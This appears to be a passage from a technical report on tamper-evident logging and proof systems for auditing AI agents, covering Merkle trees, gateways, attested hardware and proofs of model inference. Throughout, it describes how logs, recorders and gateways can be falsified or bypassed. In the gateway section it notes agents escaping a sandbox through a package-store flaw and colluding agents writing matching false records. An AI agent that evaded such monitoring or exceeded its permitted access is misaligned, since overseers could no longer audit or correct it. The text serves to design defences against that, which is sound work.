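*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that keeps this kind of log for AI agents. Its developer, Brian Kuan, designed it to run inside the agent and add one line to the chain for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Anyone with a copy of the file can check it without a key, an account or the vendor's permission.

An outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted witness service, though customers could do the same thing themselves by saving both values every day.

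Halo-record stores fingerprints of a call's arguments instead of the raw arguments, along with a summary with passwords and personal data removed. It finds these by matching common formats, so it would probably detect a credit card number but could miss a sentence about somebody's divorce.

The package's main weakness is that it runs inside the agent. An operator could modify the agent to skip the recorder for some actions or give it false entries, and the chain would still pass verification.

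Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt the tool "because it closes deals", since a customer's security team would rather test a file than trust a vendor's description of itself. So far, the users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan expects insurers to increase demand, along with standards such as AIUC-1, which requires tamper-evident logging.

### Merkle trees and witnesses

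Checking a hash chain means processing every entry. This is slow for a large log, and it can expose other customers' data to someone who wants to check a single email. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. For four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d:

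root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

Here H is the hash function. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies that entry along with d and H(a, b). The person checking calculates c from the entry, then H(c, d), then the root, and compares the result with the root a witness saved. They learn nothing about the other three entries except their fingerprints.

The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries it needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, in the same order, plus new entries. Public logs of website certificates already work this way, and Ghanem and Al-Bander use them as the model for the second-highest grade on their evidence scale.

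An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one root to a regulator and another to a customer. Both versions would pass every check. The regulator and the customer can prevent this by getting the root from the same witness, or by comparing the roots they received.

Proving that an entry is absent is harder than proving that it is present. If a client asks whether the firm's agent emailed a certain newspaper, the operator can't use a tree ordered by time to give a short proof that it didn't. The operator could build a second tree sorted by recipient and reveal the two neighbouring entries that the newspaper's address would fall between. This would prove only that the email isn't in the log, since the agent may have sent it without logging it.

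### Records written by a gateway

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's tool calls must pass through. It makes its own record of each call, so a harness that falsifies the agent's log can't alter the gateway's copy. Nian and colleagues built a gateway called Aegis that checks and records tool calls. Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call would add less than a second to a run with 100 calls, so speed is not a good reason for an operator to refuse a gateway.

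Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports a delay of under ten microseconds, about a thousand times shorter. But this is the time to decide whether an action is allowed, whereas the Aegis figure includes making a protected record. Tallam tested only the core of the decision engine and leaves a trial with live agents to future work.

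Besides individual calls, Tallam's gateway would record the whole chain of delegation, from the person who set the task to the last sub-agent. Each agent could pass on only part of its own authority. The gateway's decisions would also depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent that had read a confidential file might lose permission to send external email for the rest of the session, even though each action would be acceptable by itself. An auditor who read the decision later could see both the rule and the earlier step that triggered it.

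The gateway's position determines which events it can miss. A gateway between the model and the harness would have recorded the replies that SWE-agent rejected without logging, but one between the harness and the tools would have missed them because they never became tool calls.

The agent may also find a way around the gateway. The usual precaution is to give passwords and access keys only to the gateway, so that the agent's direct connections to the mail server or bank fail. Tallam would also block an action unless every control that applies to it responds. If the operator treats the recorder as one of those controls, a broken recorder stops the agent instead of leaving a gap in the log. Neither precaution is perfect. In July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a flaw in a package store they were allowed to use.

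An operator who owns the gateway can falsify its record as easily as any other log. The record is much more convincing when a different party runs the gateway. For example, a bank that buys an agent from a vendor could send the agent's calls through its own gateway so that it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's records, though the bank's customers would still have to rely on the bank's records.

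### Records from every participant

An agent's task can involve several organisations, and no single gateway handles all of its traffic. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

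Their proposal, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, has every participant keep its own record:

- The user's software records the request and any approvals.
- Each agent records its actions and the tasks it delegates.
- Each outside service records what it did.

The participants also pass along an audit context with every request, for example in the header of a web request. The context contains an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, and the identities of the party acting and the party it acts for. An auditor can use it to collect the separate records and put them in order. If the user's agent asked the agency for the cheapest fare and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the auditor can see from the records that the error happened at the agency.

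Two further protections are optional. An attestation links a record to the identity of whoever produced it. A transparency log, which a third party can run, issues a receipt for the record, so the organisation that wrote it can't later deny that the record existed.

The draft also allows each agent's operator to run its own record store and exchange copies with the other side over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operator than an independent store would. But if an operator later edited its own copy, it would no longer match the copy that the other side received.

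This method comes closest of those described here to meeting Zhao and colleagues' coverage condition, because parties other than the operator write some of the records. The booking agency can't hide the business-class ticket by deleting its own entry if the airline has one too. A record that refers to a missing event also exposes the gap. But an agent could omit the audit context from a request, which would then look like unrelated traffic. Services could discourage this by refusing requests without a context, but they are unlikely to do so while few agents send one. Two participants could also agree to write matching false records.

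The draft is an early-stage individual submission by two people. No IETF working group had adopted it as of the September version, which expires in March 2027.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who has reviewed the program's source code can compare this fingerprint with the one expected for that code and confirm that the machine is running that program. The program can also create a signing key inside the protected area. If the processor's signature covers this key too, the outsider can check that later log entries signed with the key came from the same program.

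*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern general-purpose processors and some AI chips already have such features. They reveal whether someone changed the recorder before it wrote anything, which hash chains and witnesses can't do. The altered harness in Dai and colleagues' experiment would have had a different fingerprint from the published version, so an evaluator who accepted only that version would have rejected its records.

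The attestation would have been valid for the unmodified SWE-agent even though its logs had gaps, because the gaps came from the published code running as written. Someone has to read the code to find what it fails to record.

A recorder in protected hardware can also sign false inputs. If the operator's approval page reports that the employee "alvarez" pressed a button, the recorder will sign that entry even if nobody pressed anything. The operator can reduce this risk by having the employee's phone sign each approval, but anyone checking the log must then trust the phone instead of the web page.

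An outsider must also trust the processor's manufacturer and its engineering. Researchers have broken several designs of this kind, sometimes by attaching equipment to the hardware, and the operator often has the machine in its own building. Ghanem and Al-Bander give attested records their highest evidence grade, but they explicitly assume that the hardware isn't compromised.

Secure hardware can also host an evaluation. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and a program that both have reviewed runs the test and signs the score. Neither has to reveal what it loaded to the other, and the developer can't substitute another model or edit the result. The hardware only has to run the model once, so this should take far less computation than proving every calculation mathematically. Ghanem and Al-Bander count such an attested benchmark as top-grade evidence for that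 one run. It doesn't show what a customer's agent did later, and they propose extending the same protection to deployed agents' tool calls.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A cryptographic proof can establish which model produced a reply, even if the hardware isn't trusted. The provider publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the model's weights, and attaches to each reply a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built to expose companies that secretly substitute another model and attackers who tamper with replies. The tool-call test in AgentTrace, by contrast, provides only probabilistic evidence of a model's identity.

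The methods rest on a fact from algebra. The prover turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers and combines them into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere if the calculation is correct. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d roots. If the checker evaluates it at a random point in a field F with |F| elements, then:

chance of missing an error ≤ d / |F|

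The field can be enormous, so this chance is tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that draws most of its random points from a field of about 2^124 elements. Practical systems need many such steps, and Solberg calculates an error of at most 2^−103 for each round of Sable's protocol.

Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A rounding difference can change one word, which can then change everything after it. Both FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and in Sable's version it differs at 13.7%. Unless the provider serves customers the whole-number version, the proof will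 be about a slightly different model from the one that answered.

The figures below for FlashProve's speed and size come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the rest come from Solberg.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Three Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters |
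| Text per proof | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point |

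The overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because each system used a different model and baseline. FlashProve is still a large advance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, but in batches of 24 requests. At that rate, a full batch takes nearly four minutes. The provider also needs 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

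#### What these proofs leave out for agents

By default, FlashProve checks only the next token after the input text. Checking a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs and, at the measured speed, about 77 minutes on one chip. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply at once, but it applies a looser test than whether each token was the one the model ranked highest. The optional setting also doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots and agents often use to choose among likely tokens.

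A truncated reply also passes FlashProve's check as a valid shorter reply. This matters a lot for agents because a model often writes an explanation first and the tool call last, so an operator could remove the tool call from the log and still present a valid proof of the explanation. Sable would catch this because it proves where the reply stopped. Solberg has an interest in pointing out FlashProve's limits, but the limits are specific, and others can check them in the published code.

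The length of agent runs is another obstacle. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, FlashProve's tests cover about one step and Sable's about sixteen. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs reveal enough to leak a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove replies from ordinary production systems without converting the model to whole numbers or disclosing hidden prompts and reasoning. The method works by setting limits on the rounding error of each operation. Tests on five models rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results, so honest providers should pass. The evidence that dishonest providers would fail comes from mathematical proofs that Song checked by computer.

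Mistakes in the software can undermine any of these systems. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security company used flaws in Google's prover code to "prove" a better result than Google's without any scientific advance. Google has since fixed the code. Anthropic's team wrote a second verifier whose correctness a computer has checked, and it agreed with the everyday verifier on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

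Even a flawless proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. A bank that runs an agent on a hosted model could store the provider's proofs in its execution log, and an auditor could use them to check that the bank hadn't invented the model's words. The proofs would expose the sentence that Dai and colleagues' harness inserted, but not the reply it left out, and they wouldn't show whether the bank's software carried out a tool call the model wrote. The bank could also send the model a doctored prompt after an incident, get a harmless reply and present a genuine proof of it. Having an outside party timestamp each request and reply would make this substitution harder.

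#### Proving a sample

Proving a reply takes 72 times the normal computation, so few providers will prove every one. They could instead prove a random sample chosen by an auditor, and proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computation needed to run the model. An auditor who checks 3,000 random replies has a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for one reply in 1,000. The provider must commit to all its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, which it can do with a Merkle tree and an outside witness.

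*NanoZK* (2026) lists checking a sample of replies among its intended uses, along with medical and legal decisions that can wait a few minutes for a proof. It reports measurements only on small pieces of a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a lighter check for each reply because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query. Sampling and lighter checks suit a customer who wants to know whether a provider is generally honest. An investigation of one email still requires the provider to be able to prove the specific reply involved.

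### Checking a property without reading the log

Suppose a client of the invented firm wants to know whether every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had an approved grant. The firm doesn't want to show the client the emails' recipients or contents.

With ordinary software, the firm can give an auditor a list of deliveries from the mail gateway and a list of grants from the authorization server. Both lists include times but have fingerprints made with a secret key instead of recipients and attachments. For each delivery, the auditor looks for a matching grant that was valid when the email went out. The auditor also learns how many emails the agent sent, when it sent them and which ones went to the same recipient. In a small firm, that might be enough to guess a recipient's name.

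The auditor also has to trust that the firm calculated the fingerprints from the real records. If the firm has already committed to its records in a Merkle tree, the auditor can partly check this by choosing 300 at random and asking to see only those. If all 300 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are wrong, but this requires reading 300 private emails.

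Secure hardware could let an auditor check the logs without reading them. The firm and the auditor would agree on a short program that loads both logs, compares their roots with the ones a witness holds, and looks for a delivery without a grant. The program would run in the hardware's protected area and release only a signed verdict. The number of questions would need a limit, because an auditor could otherwise work through a list of names and ask whether the agent had emailed each one.

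A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, could give the same answer without requiring trust in a hardware manufacturer. General-purpose systems can prove the result of almost any program, but they are slow. On the blog of Succinct, a company that develops such systems, Rothblum cites Justin Thaler's estimate that proving a calculation takes ten thousand to a million times as much computation as doing it. If matching the two lists takes a hundredth of a second, the proof would take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours at the same computing speed, which is acceptable for a monthly audit.

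Questions about meaning, such as whether an email was deceptive, are much harder. The firm could have a language model read the emails, then prove which model gave the verdict without revealing the emails. *NanoZK* can hide a model's input from an auditor, but only on the small pieces tested so far, and proving a large model's verdict on a month of email would take a lot of computation. Secure hardware is more practical for now. Either method would show the auditor that the agreed model had read the committed emails, but the auditor would have to find out separately how often that model mistakes a deceptive email for an honest one.
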